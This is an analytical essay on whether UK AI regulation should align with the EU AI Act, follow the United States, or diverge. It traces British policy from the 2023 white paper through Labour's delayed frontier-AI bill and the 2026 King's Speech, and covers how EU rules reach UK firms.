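# Should UK AI regulation align with the EU AI Act, follow the US, or diverge?

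## The three options and Britain's 2023 decision to rely on existing regulators

Britain has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Since March 2023 its governments have relied on existing regulators, such as those for data protection, competition, broadcasting, finance and medicines, to apply the powers they already have to AI in their own fields. This is usually called sector-led regulation. The European Union instead passed a single statute in 2024, the EU AI Act, which covers the whole economy. In the United States, Congress has passed nothing comparable, and the strictest rules for AI developers come from a handful of states.

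Britain has three options. It could align with the EU, either by passing a similar law or, in the strongest version, by "dynamic alignment", a commitment to adopt EU rules in a field and keep adopting them as they change. It could follow the United States. Or it could diverge from both and keep, or write, its own rules. One reason to align is that British firms that sell AI in the EU must obey the Act there whatever Parliament does. A reason to follow the US is that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, comes largely from American companies. Divergence would use the freedom to write different rules, which was one of the aims of Brexit. Kevin Fong, a doctor who presents a BBC programme on AI, described Britain's approach as "a mid-Atlantic position" in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025).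 *Digital regulation*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, also places Britain between the EU at one end of a spectrum and, arguably, the US federal government at the other.

The three systems regulate different parties, so placing them on a single spectrum is a bit misleading. EU law puts duties on both the company that develops an AI model and the business that uses it. The American state laws on frontier AI apply to the developer. British regulators mostly deal with products already in use, and much of the British debate is about whether regulating use is enough.

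### How the EU AI Act works

The EU AI Act sorts AI by risk and imposes heavier duties on riskier systems. It bans some uses outright, including scraping faces from the internet to build a recognition database, inferring the emotions of workers or pupils (outside medical and safety uses), predicting from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime, and social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment.

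High-risk systems are legal but carry heavy duties. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a lift, or if it is used in a way the Act lists as sensitive, in areas such as hiring, credit scoring, education, public benefits, policing and border control. For example, a company that wants to sell software for ranking job applicants in the EU must first set up a process for managing risks, examine its training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs and a way for a human to intervene, and test for accuracy and security. It then declares that the product conforms to the Act and registers it in an EU database. For most uses on the list, the company assesses conformity itself, without an outside inspector. The employer who buys the software has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions,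 put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs and tell the people affected.

Below that level, the Act mostly requires transparency. Companies must make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, and must label deepfakes. The Act imposes no new duties of this kind on most other software, such as spam filters.

A separate chapter of the Act places duties directly on the developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other firms build into their products. Every developer must document its model, give the firms that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that the largest models, those trained with more than 10^25 calculations, pose a "systemic risk". Their developers must also test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find, secure the model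 against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the social effects of AI, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that almost all the major AI companies had signed up.

Fines for banned uses can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them in its Digital Omnibus, a package to delay and simplify parts of EU digital law.

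### What "following the US" means in December 2026

This option is much harder to pin down, because Washington and several of the states disagree about whether AI developers need rules at all.

President Trump's administration wants as few AI rules as possible, and wants the states to stop writing them. Congress refused twice in 2025 to pre-empt state AI laws, which would have meant displacing them with a federal law on the same subject. Senators struck a pre-emption clause from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1, and Congress later kept similar language out of the annual defence bill, as Axios reported in *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). In it, he argued that fifty different regimes make compliance hard, particularly for start-ups,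 and called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

A president cannot repeal a state's statute by order, so this order relies on lawsuits and funding conditions. It told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Secretary to list "onerous" state AI laws, and made states with listed laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, as far as federal law allows. Officials also had to draft a pre-emption bill for Congress that would leave in place otherwise lawful state rules on child safety and on a state's own use of AI. The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

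Federal policy on frontier models is voluntary cooperation. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order of 2 June, created a scheme in which developers may give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. Officials finalised the scheme in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

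Meanwhile, US states have passed their own laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, cuts the reporting deadline to 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), called it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These laws are narrower than the EU Act, their fines are small for companies of this size, and they place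 no obligations on an employer that only uses AI to screen job applicants.

Congress may yet change the US approach. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, circulated a draft bill that would suspend state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By September, three senior senators were negotiating a tougher bill. According to a Reuters account relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would require developers of the most advanced models to design against catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to appeal in the federal courts, and override state laws. The senators had not published a text, and the extent of the blocking power was still under discussion.

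So a British minister who promised to follow the US could mean no binding rules, California's disclosure rules or, if the Senate talks succeed, a power to stop a model's release. The meaning has also changed quickly. In early 2024, when President Biden's executive order on AI was still in force, Steptoe's *UK articulates pro-innovation approach to AI* judged Britain less regulatory than the EU and arguably less so than the US. Following the US then would, if anything, have meant more regulation.

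### The white paper of March 2023

Britain settled on its own course before the EU Act was final. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published its white paper, a formal statement of policy, on 29 March 2023. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), ministers gave regulators five principles to apply:

- safety: an AI system should be secure and work reliably for as long as it is in use
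- transparency: people should be able to learn when a company is using AI and, where it matters, how the system reached its answer
- fairness: AI should not discriminate unlawfully or override anyone's legal rights
- accountability: it should be clear who answers for the system at each stage
- redress: people should be able to challenge a harmful decision

None of the five principles had legal force. Ministers wrote that "rigid and onerous" legislation could hold back innovation and slow the government's response to new technology. They expected to give regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles when parliamentary time allowed, but said they might not if the voluntary version worked. The Sunak government left office in July 2024 without introducing that duty. Ministers also decided against a new AI regulator because they thought a cross-sector body would probably clash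 with the existing expert regulators. A small central team in government would track risks and keep the regulators consistent.

The white paper's case against an EU-style law rests on the idea that a technology's risk depends on where it is used, so ministers refused to attach risk levels to whole sectors or technologies. They thought it would be wrong, for example, to class AI that spots superficial scratches on machinery as high-risk just because the machinery is in critical infrastructure, or to apply the same rules to an online clothes shop's customer-service chatbot as to a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. Regulators had also told them that a proper risk assessment should count the harm from *not* using AI, for example in heavy industry or health care. Ministers declined to write a fixed legal definition of AI because they expected it to go out of date soon. Freshfields, in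 *UK staying the course on pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, read this as a dismissal of a wide-ranging EU-style Act.

The point about opportunity cost seems right, and the worry about definitions was reasonable in a year when chatbots were changing every few months. The scratches example is weaker, because the Act that the EU eventually passed does not treat all AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk. In that area it lists only safety components in the running of services such as water, gas and electricity supply, and a developer can avoid the high-risk label by showing that a listed system does a narrow procedural task and poses no significant risk. Both approaches therefore consider context, but they differ in who judges it. The EU wrote a list into law and allowed exceptions, while Britain left the judgement to each regulator.

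The white paper also contains some evidence that weakens its own case. Companies had told ministers that the lack of cross-cutting AI rules created uncertainty and inconsistency. The UK government illustrated this with an invented firm, AI Fairness Insurance Limited, which wants to set premiums with an algorithm and has to work out how data protection, equality, consumer and financial services law all apply. Ministers hoped that shared principles and better coordination would solve the problem. This depended on regulators with very different statutes interpreting five short principles in roughly the same way, although nothing obliged them to.

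### The 2024 response and the AI Safety Institute

The consultation drew 409 written responses. By the time the government answered them in February 2024, ChatGPT and its rivals had shifted the debate towards general-purpose models. Ministers had noticed that these models fit badly into a system organised by sector, because they can be used across many.

Britain's first response was to set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models and researches their risks. It was created to test the models that leading developers committed to share with governments at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The institute has no regulatory powers, so it can test a model before release only if the developer consents.

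The government's second answer was a conditional promise to legislate. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its formal response to the consultation, ministers accepted that every country would eventually need AI legislation, and set out a case for binding requirements on the few companies that build highly capable general-purpose models. They argued that acting before they understood the risks would sacrifice benefits and leave Britain unable to adapt, so they declined to name a date and said they would legislate when they were "confident that it is the right thing to do". They also set aside £10 million for regulators to build up expertise, and asked a number of them to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024.

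The government made a bigger concession than it appeared to when it accepted in 2024 that someone would probably have to regulate the developers of the most powerful models. Its position in 2023 had been to regulate how AI was used, not the technology itself.

### How the regulators do it

At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, a report on evidence that three of them gave to Parliament in February 2026.

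The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) probably has the widest reach, because most AI that affects people processes their personal data. It issued guidance with the Alan Turing Institute on explaining AI decisions in 2021, and later updated its general guidance on AI and data protection. It can also enforce data protection law. In October 2023 it sent Snapchat's owner, Snap, a preliminary enforcement notice over the chatbot My AI, because Snap might not have properly assessed the privacy risks, especially to children. Snap redid the assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024. Sector-led regulation worked more or less as designed in this case, although the chatbot was already on the market when the ICO stepped in.

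The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has reviewed the market for foundation models, the large models on which other products run. It also has a newer power to designate a company as having "strategic market status" and impose conduct rules tailored to that company. Its first decisions under this power concerned Google and Apple, and Slaughter and May expected the regime to be flexible enough to deal with AI if needed. Critics doubt the CMA's willingness to act more than its powers. Birtwistle pointed out to MPs and peers that the government had replaced the CMA's chair with a former Amazon executive and that the CMA then dropped its inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. The CMA said it closed the case because Microsoft had not taken control of OpenAI.

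Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, which covers AI-generated material on social media much as it covers any other material. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the committee that Parliament had deliberately left harmful but legal content out of the Act, except where it harms children. Most AI-made misinformation therefore falls outside Ofcom's powers.

These three regulators and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), set up in July 2020, so that companies don't get four different answers. Its staff share research on algorithms, and in 2024 it launched a pilot AI and Digital Hub where firms could ask questions that fell within several regulators' remits. The DRCF has no legal powers. Computer Weekly noted that Ofcom, the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) also cannot refuse a new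 AI product or approve one in advance.

### Financial services as a test case

Existing rules should have the best chance of being enough in finance, where the regulators are well funded by British standards and the rules are extensive. The FCA protects consumers and oversees markets, and the Bank of England is responsible for financial stability. Neither has written rules specific to AI.

The FCA argues that its existing rules are flexible enough to cover AI. Its main example is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, as the law firm Linklaters explained in *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*. If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, the EU lists that system as high-risk, and its developer must document and test it before sale. Britain doesn't classify the system, but the bank may have broken the Consumer Duty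 if the system treats customers badly, and the Equality Act if it discriminates, just as if a person had made the decision. This approach is attractive because the rules don't go out of date and the bank can't blame the software.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee was not persuaded, and in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), which followed an inquiry begun in February 2025, MPs accused the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury of a "wait and see" approach that exposed the public and the financial system to serious harm. According to SCL's summary, *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms* (2026), these harms included opaque decisions, the exclusion of disadvantaged customers, more fraud, and unregulated financial advice from tools such as ChatGPT. The unregulated advice is the hardest of these for the FCA's argument to address, because the Consumer Duty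 binds firms the FCA regulates, and the developer of a general chatbot usually isn't one.

The MPs' requests were fairly modest. They wanted the FCA and the Bank to run stress tests that simulate a market shock set off by AI, and FCA guidance by the end of 2026 on how the consumer rules apply to AI and how much senior managers should understand about the systems they oversee, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*. Those requests do not contradict the FCA's premise. The committee complained that firms and customers could not tell what the existing rules required, which a regulator can fix without an Act of Parliament.

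### What Parliament and the critics concluded

In August 2023, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, calling for a tightly focused AI bill in that autumn's King's Speech. The committee warned that if Britain waited, laws such as the EU AI Act could become the de facto standard and be hard to displace. Ministers did not take the advice. In its final report, in May 2024, the committee told the next government to be ready to legislate if the regulators' powers proved inadequate, and called the £10 million for regulators clearly insufficient. It also raised concerns that some developers had not given the AI Safety Institute access to their models before release.

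The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee disagreed about the urgency of a new law. In *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024), it judged broad legislation on these models premature and wanted Britain to take its own path, learning from the EU, the US and China without copying any of them. It also thought the government had become too preoccupied with catastrophic risk and was giving too little attention to the commercial opportunity and to nearer problems such as copyright. It still wanted stronger powers for the main regulators, and its advice on their capacity was much the same as the other committee's.

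Birtwistle, of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that AI is regulated in Britain, "but only incidentally and not well". He said very few rules apply to developing, fine-tuning, hosting, selling or buying AI outside safety-critical fields such as medicine. Some of the areas where AI affects people most, he said, such as recruitment, employment and the administration of benefits and tax, have no dedicated regulator to apply the five principles. He thought existing regulators lacked both money and power. In *Regulating AI in the UK* (July 2023), the institute had suggested that the government consider an AI ombudsman, because people harmed by an automated decision often have nowhere obvious to complain. Fong told the same committee about a Norwegian man who asked a chatbot about himself and was falsely told that he had murdered two of his children.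 When he complained, the company could offer him little, and he took legal action.

The UK government has argued fairly consistently that equality, data protection and consumer law already apply to AI, that regulators who know their sectors will apply them better than a new body would, and that central coordination and some extra money can deal with the gaps. In 2023 it said that regulators should clarify existing routes to redress and that its policy would create no new rights "at this stage". The Joint Committee on Human Rights rejected the government's position in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, and called the law "patchy and confused".

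The regulators support the government's reliance on existing bodies but contradict it on funding. Witnesses from the EHRC, the ICO and Ofcom told the committee in February 2026 that the Equality Act largely covers discrimination by AI, and that they would rather have a coordinating body than a single AI regulator. But Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, said that its budget had stood at £17.1 million since 2012, equivalent to a 35% cut. The £10 million of 2024 looks small beside that cut, because split evenly among 13 regulators it comes to less than £800,000 each. More money would let the EHRC act sooner against an employer whose hiring software discriminates, but it would not give the EHRC, the ICO or Ofcom a say before the software went on sale.

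## Labour's promise of binding rules and its move towards Washington, 2024 to mid-2026

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election, as quoted by Computer Weekly, pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", which the Conservatives had put off. It also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Existing regulators would continue to oversee everyone else, with help from a new Regulatory Innovation Office.

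In February 2024, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, outlined Labour's plan to make sure leading AI developers kept the voluntary safety commitments they had already made. According to Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, Labour would put those commitments into law and require developers to release their safety data. Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* contrasted the plan with the EU AI Act at the time. Labour's plan covered only developers of frontier AI, while the Act also covers employers who screen job applicants with software.

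In government, Labour's plan became a requirement for companies to submit large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, to AISI for testing before release, according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. AISI would no longer have needed developers' consent to test their models, but the requirement was much weaker than a licence. A developer could still have released a model that did badly, unless Parliament also gave someone the power to stop it.

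Labour's first chance to announce an AI bill was the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, in which the monarch reads out the government's legislative programme. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) names a bill for almost every promise of legislation, but not for AI. Its one sentence on AI, in a paragraph about employment rights, says ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models. GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* reported that the government had pulled an AI bill from the speech at the last minute, for undisclosed reasons.

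Donald Trump's hostility to AI rules can't explain that first delay. Joe Biden was still president, and his executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the federal government.

### The Action Plan and the missing consultation

Keir Starmer's government set out its main AI policy on 13 January 2025, when it endorsed the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford. Most of the plan concerns growth. Ministers agreed to expand public computing capacity for AI at least twentyfold by 2030, to create "AI Growth Zones" where data centres would get power and planning approval faster, and to open up public data for research. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, noted a shift in tone from safety and risk to opportunity and growth. A critic in Just Security,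 an American law and policy site, complained that Kyle now sounded like the technology industry.

Yet Labour made its firmest commitment on frontier AI in the same document, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the UK government's formal response to Clifford. It promised to consult on legislation to protect the public from "critical risks" posed by the next generation of the most powerful models. It also said it intended to make AISI a statutory body, and gave spring 2025 as the delivery date. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) records that, days later, ministers told the Commons science committee that AI-specific legislation was required and that a consultation would follow shortly.

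The government had still not introduced its proposals for binding AI rules by June 2025. On 10 February, the science minister, Patrick Vallance, told peers that the government was "continuing to refine the proposals", and it was still refining them on 29 April, according to the parliamentary record on Parallel Parliament (2025). In June, the minister Chris Bryant told MPs that the government would introduce proposals as soon as it had them, in an exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

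By then Kyle had changed the plan. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*, citing a Guardian report, said the bill would be delayed by at least a year while ministers prepared a broader one that covered copyright as well as safety. Ministers and the House of Lords had already fought at length over whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted books, music and films without permission. Widening the bill tied a duty on a few developers, which had fairly broad support, to a dispute that ministers did not know how to settle. In spring 2026 the government said it "no longer has a preferred option" on copyright.

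Ministers then stopped giving dates. In November 2025 a minister told the Lords that she could not confirm the timing of any bill, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote in January 2026 that the government does not speculate about future legislation and that Britain should regulate nearly all AI at the point of use. Regulating most AI this way was consistent with the manifesto, which had promised rules only for a small minority of AI.

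### A treaty signed and a declaration refused

On 5 September 2024 Britain signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. The Council of Europe, which drew up the European Convention on Human Rights, is a human rights body separate from the EU.

A state that ratifies the treaty must ensure that AI used by its public authorities, or by companies acting for them, is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must have a way to assess and reduce risks, ensure people get enough information to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights, and give them somewhere to complain. It must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. The state must address the risks from other private companies' use of AI too, but may choose how. National security is exempt, and the treaty creates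 no fines and no court.

Signing the treaty signals an intention to join, but a state is bound only once it ratifies. Britain had not ratified by the end of 2025. Ratifying it would not require a British version of the EU AI Act, since ministers could argue that equality, data protection and human rights law already meets many of the treaty's requirements.

Five months after signing, Britain refused to sign a much weaker text, the declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. The declaration had no legal force, and about 60 countries endorsed it, including France, China and India. The United States also declined to sign. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

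Critics doubted the government's explanation for refusing to sign the declaration. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he struggled to see what in it the government disagreed with, and Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, said the refusal risked undercutting Britain's credibility on AI safety. The government's complaint about security had some basis, because the declaration contained little about the dangerous capabilities that had dominated the Bletchley summit. But vague summit declarations are normal, and governments usually sign them.

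Britain took the same side as Washington in both decisions, so they do not show a turn from Europe to America. The US under Biden signed the Council of Europe treaty on the same day as Britain, and the American president changed before the second decision.

At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February, three days after the Paris summit closed, Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle insisted that its work would not change. That seems broadly right for the testing of frontier models, but the new name also suited a US administration that associated "AI safety" with censorship. The US dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute that June.

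### How much was due to American pressure?

The best direct evidence comes from the delay to the AI bill in February 2025. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* attributed repeated postponements to fear of a backlash from the new US administration, and City AM reported that ministers did not want to discourage investment by American technology firms. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, also linked the bill's absence to attacks on European regulation by Elon Musk and the US vice-president, JD Vance. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump* reported that Vance had condemned "excessive regulation" in his Paris speech.

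TechRepublic's account and Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) both rely on a single Guardian story, which quoted anonymous Labour sources. No minister has confirmed the story. The timing fits, since the government promised a consultation a week before Trump's inauguration and was backing away from it a month after.

Ministers also had domestic reasons to hesitate. They badly wanted growth, the copyright dispute was getting worse, and some MPs objected to regulating models at all. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, told Vallance at a Science, Innovation and Technology Committee hearing (*Oral evidence*, 2025) that "you do not regulate a wheel; you regulate the car". The analogy is imperfect, because tyres have to meet legal standards before anyone fits them to a car. American pressure probably explains much of the February 2025 delay but none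 of the July 2024 delay, and the later ones had at least one other cause.

A more specific reason Britain might defer to Washington on AI is that AISI depends on American companies to give it access to their models. It could lose this valuable access if a British law antagonised those companies or their government. By November 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes it as the only body outside the US to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

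But voluntary access proved vulnerable even without a British law. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release, and had then withdrawn the request. A statutory duty to share them would have given the companies a legal reason to refuse, but it might also have led some to release their models later in Britain, or not at all.

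### The Tech Prosperity Deal and the digital services tax

Britain's closest formal tie to American AI policy is the Technology Prosperity Deal, which the two governments published on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It covers AI, quantum computing, civil nuclear power and related fields such as 6G. On AI, the governments agreed to promote "pro-innovation" policy, share research resources, and have AISI work with its American counterpart on ways to measure what models can do. A ministerial working group was to meet within six months, with a formal review every year.

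*UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), by the British technology trade association techUK, lists the deal's attractions for British companies as access to American computing power and data, joint research, and easier sales in the US if the two countries cooperate on standards. American companies including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the deal. techUK acknowledged that the governments had yet to decide which projects to fund or how much to spend.

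The deal is a memorandum of understanding, so it creates no legal obligations. It doesn't commit Britain to American AI rules or forbid a British AI bill. The two governments also made the deal's operation depend on progress with their wider trade agreement of May 2025, which gave Washington an easy way to put pressure on London.

In December 2025 the US suspended its technology deal with Britain because it was unhappy with the trade talks. American officials had complained about British food standards, online safety rules and the digital services tax. Since 2020, Britain has charged this 2% tax on the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It raises roughly £800 million a year, mostly from American companies. In August, Trump had threatened to put tariffs on countries with such taxes and restrict their access to American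 chips. Britain kept the tax, and the two governments later revived part of the deal.

The US suspended the deal over tax and food even though ministers had already shelved their AI bill. This is evidence against the idea that Britain can win US goodwill by holding back on AI regulation. The episode also shows that the government could refuse Washington when it wanted to, in this case to protect its tax revenue.

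### The bills that others wrote

Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. It passed the Lords but fell when the 2024 election was called. He reintroduced it in March 2025.

The bill would set up an AI Authority to work alongside existing regulators. It would look for gaps between them, keep their approaches consistent and check that they take AI into account. It would also accredit independent auditors and review whether laws such as those on product safety and privacy are adequate for AI. The bill would put into law principles much like those in the 2023 white paper. Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI would need a designated AI officer, and anyone training a model would have to give the Authority a record of the third-party data and copyright works they used.

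Holmes (2026), who says he wants clarity for businesses and the public, objected in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* that ministers were considering separate laws for frontier AI, copyright, chatbots and test schemes but had offered neither a draft bill nor a consultation. In the Lords he cited an Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 72% of respondents said specific regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. The minister replied that AI was already regulated according to its context. Another peer then said the EU AI Act had contributed to a 20% fall in new AI companies and could cost up to €500,000 a year for a high-risk system. He gave no source, and the Act's high-risk duties had not yet started, so they can hardly have caused much of the fall directly.

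The Authority would help with the coordination problem that the regulators' critics describe, and is a much lighter proposal than an EU-style law. The requirement for an AI officer is harder to defend because, taken literally, it would apply to a hairdresser who uses a chatbot to answer emails. The bill had no realistic chance of passing without government support, and it lapsed in spring 2026, as private members' bills do at the end of a parliamentary session.

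The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation to which most British unions belong, published a bill of its own in April 2024. It deals only with work, where Birtwistle had pointed out that no dedicated regulator exists, and it concentrates on "high-risk" decisions, such as hiring, pay, discipline and dismissal. Under the TUC's draft:

- employers would have to assess the risks of a system before using it for such decisions, consult workers or their unions, and keep a register of the systems they use
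- workers and job applicants could demand a personal explanation of a decision and have a human reconsider it
- an employer accused of discrimination by AI would have to disprove it, though one that had properly audited the system would have a defence
- dismissing someone through unfair reliance on AI would be automatically unfair, and employers could not use emotion recognition to a worker's detriment.

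Shifting the burden of proof would probably make the most difference. A rejected applicant who suspects software marked her down for her age has little chance of proving it, because the employer and the supplier hold all the evidence. Employers can reply that they often can't see how the software works either, and that small firms would struggle to audit a product bought from a large one. Under the EU AI Act, the developer does most of that checking before sale. The TUC's bill would put more of it on the employer, so it would complement EU-style rules more than duplicate them. Parliament passed Labour's Employment Rights Act in December 2025 without these provisions.

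In June 2023 the Tony Blair Institute published *A New National Purpose*, a report on AI in which the former prime minister and the former Conservative leader William Hague argued that the British state knew too little about AI to regulate it well, and should first build expertise and computing power. They proposed a well-funded national laboratory, called Sentinel, which would test frontier models and eventually work alongside a regulator. In the meantime, they wanted Britain to diverge from EU rules and stay broadly in line with the US. Firms that wanted to export could choose to have their products assessed against EU standards.

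AISI is the best argument for this view, because it resembles a small Sentinel and gained its influence through technical skill, without legal powers. But expertise doesn't oblige a developer to cooperate, and Blair and Hague expected a regulator to follow. Larry Ellison, co-founder of the American software company Oracle, is a major funder of the Tony Blair Institute.

### The King's Speech of May 2026

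The government gradually dropped the pre-release testing duty without saying so. In March 2026 the AI minister said that AISI did not need more statutory powers because the government could regulate quickly if something went wrong, according to *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* (Hersey, 2026). This reversed the manifesto's approach, which was to have rules in place before anything went wrong. The claim was also odd because the government had not managed to publish a consultation in 20 months.

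Opponents could quote Kyle against his own government. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* noted that he had said losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". More than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had backed a campaign by the group Control AI for binding rules on the most powerful systems. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported that the campaign urged Starmer to resist American pressure.

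On 13 May the King announced 37 bills, and none was an AI bill. The closest was the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would create powers to set up regulatory sandboxes. In these supervised trials, ministers would temporarily relax or suspend rules so that a company could test a product on real customers. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) gives the example of a trial of medical devices that use AI. If a trial succeeded, ministers could quickly make the change in the law permanent. The bill would also give regulators a stronger duty to consider economic growth.

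Ministers wrote that the bill "is not about deregulation" and promised safeguards for consumers, workers and human rights. Sandboxes can be a sensible way to find out whether an old rule still serves a purpose, and the FCA has run one for years, but the evidence that AI companies need this one is thin. Ministers reported that nearly a third of British AI start-up leaders were considering moving abroad because of "regulatory complexity and capital constraints", but that figure doesn't show how many just wanted easier access to money. In 2026 Labour offered companies relief from existing requirements through a bill that does nothing about frontier AI, although in 2024 it had promised new requirements for the largest developers.

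Labour did keep its manifesto promise to ban sexual deepfakes. Creating one of an adult is now an offence, and the Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, also makes it a crime to make or supply tools designed to produce them. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the Act lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI services, including chatbots, to deal with illegal content, and requires them to report on progress by the end of 2026 if they have not already put draft rules to Parliament. Labour was evidently willing to regulate AI when the harm was specific and the victims easy to identify. Starmer left office in summer 2026 without a bill on frontier models, which left the decision to Andy Burnham.

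## How trade with the EU limits British divergence, 2025 to 2026

The current text of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers British companies that put an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, even for free. It also covers British companies if someone uses their AI system's output in the EU. A recruitment agency in Manchester that uses AI to rank candidates for a client in Madrid therefore has duties under the Act, even if nobody has sold the software in Spain.

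### One product, three customers

Suppose a small UK company sells CV-screening software to employers in Leeds, Belfast and Dublin. The software reads job applications and ranks the applicants.

The Dublin sale brings the company under the Act. Hiring is on the high-risk list, and the exemption for narrow procedural tasks is unlikely to help because it excludes systems that profile people. The company therefore takes on all the Act's duties for developers of high-risk systems. Because it is outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there to hold the paperwork and deal with the authorities. Its duties continue after the sale because, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes, companies must still monitor how their high-risk systems perform in use.

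The company has more time than it expected because the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July 2026, moved the start date for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that technical standards and national authorities were running late, which had made the burden on companies "heavier than expected".

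If the company sells its software in Dublin before December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only once it significantly changes the design. This concession may not last long for software that the company keeps improving. If the software is meant for public authorities, such as city councils, the company must comply by August 2030 even if it leaves the design unchanged.

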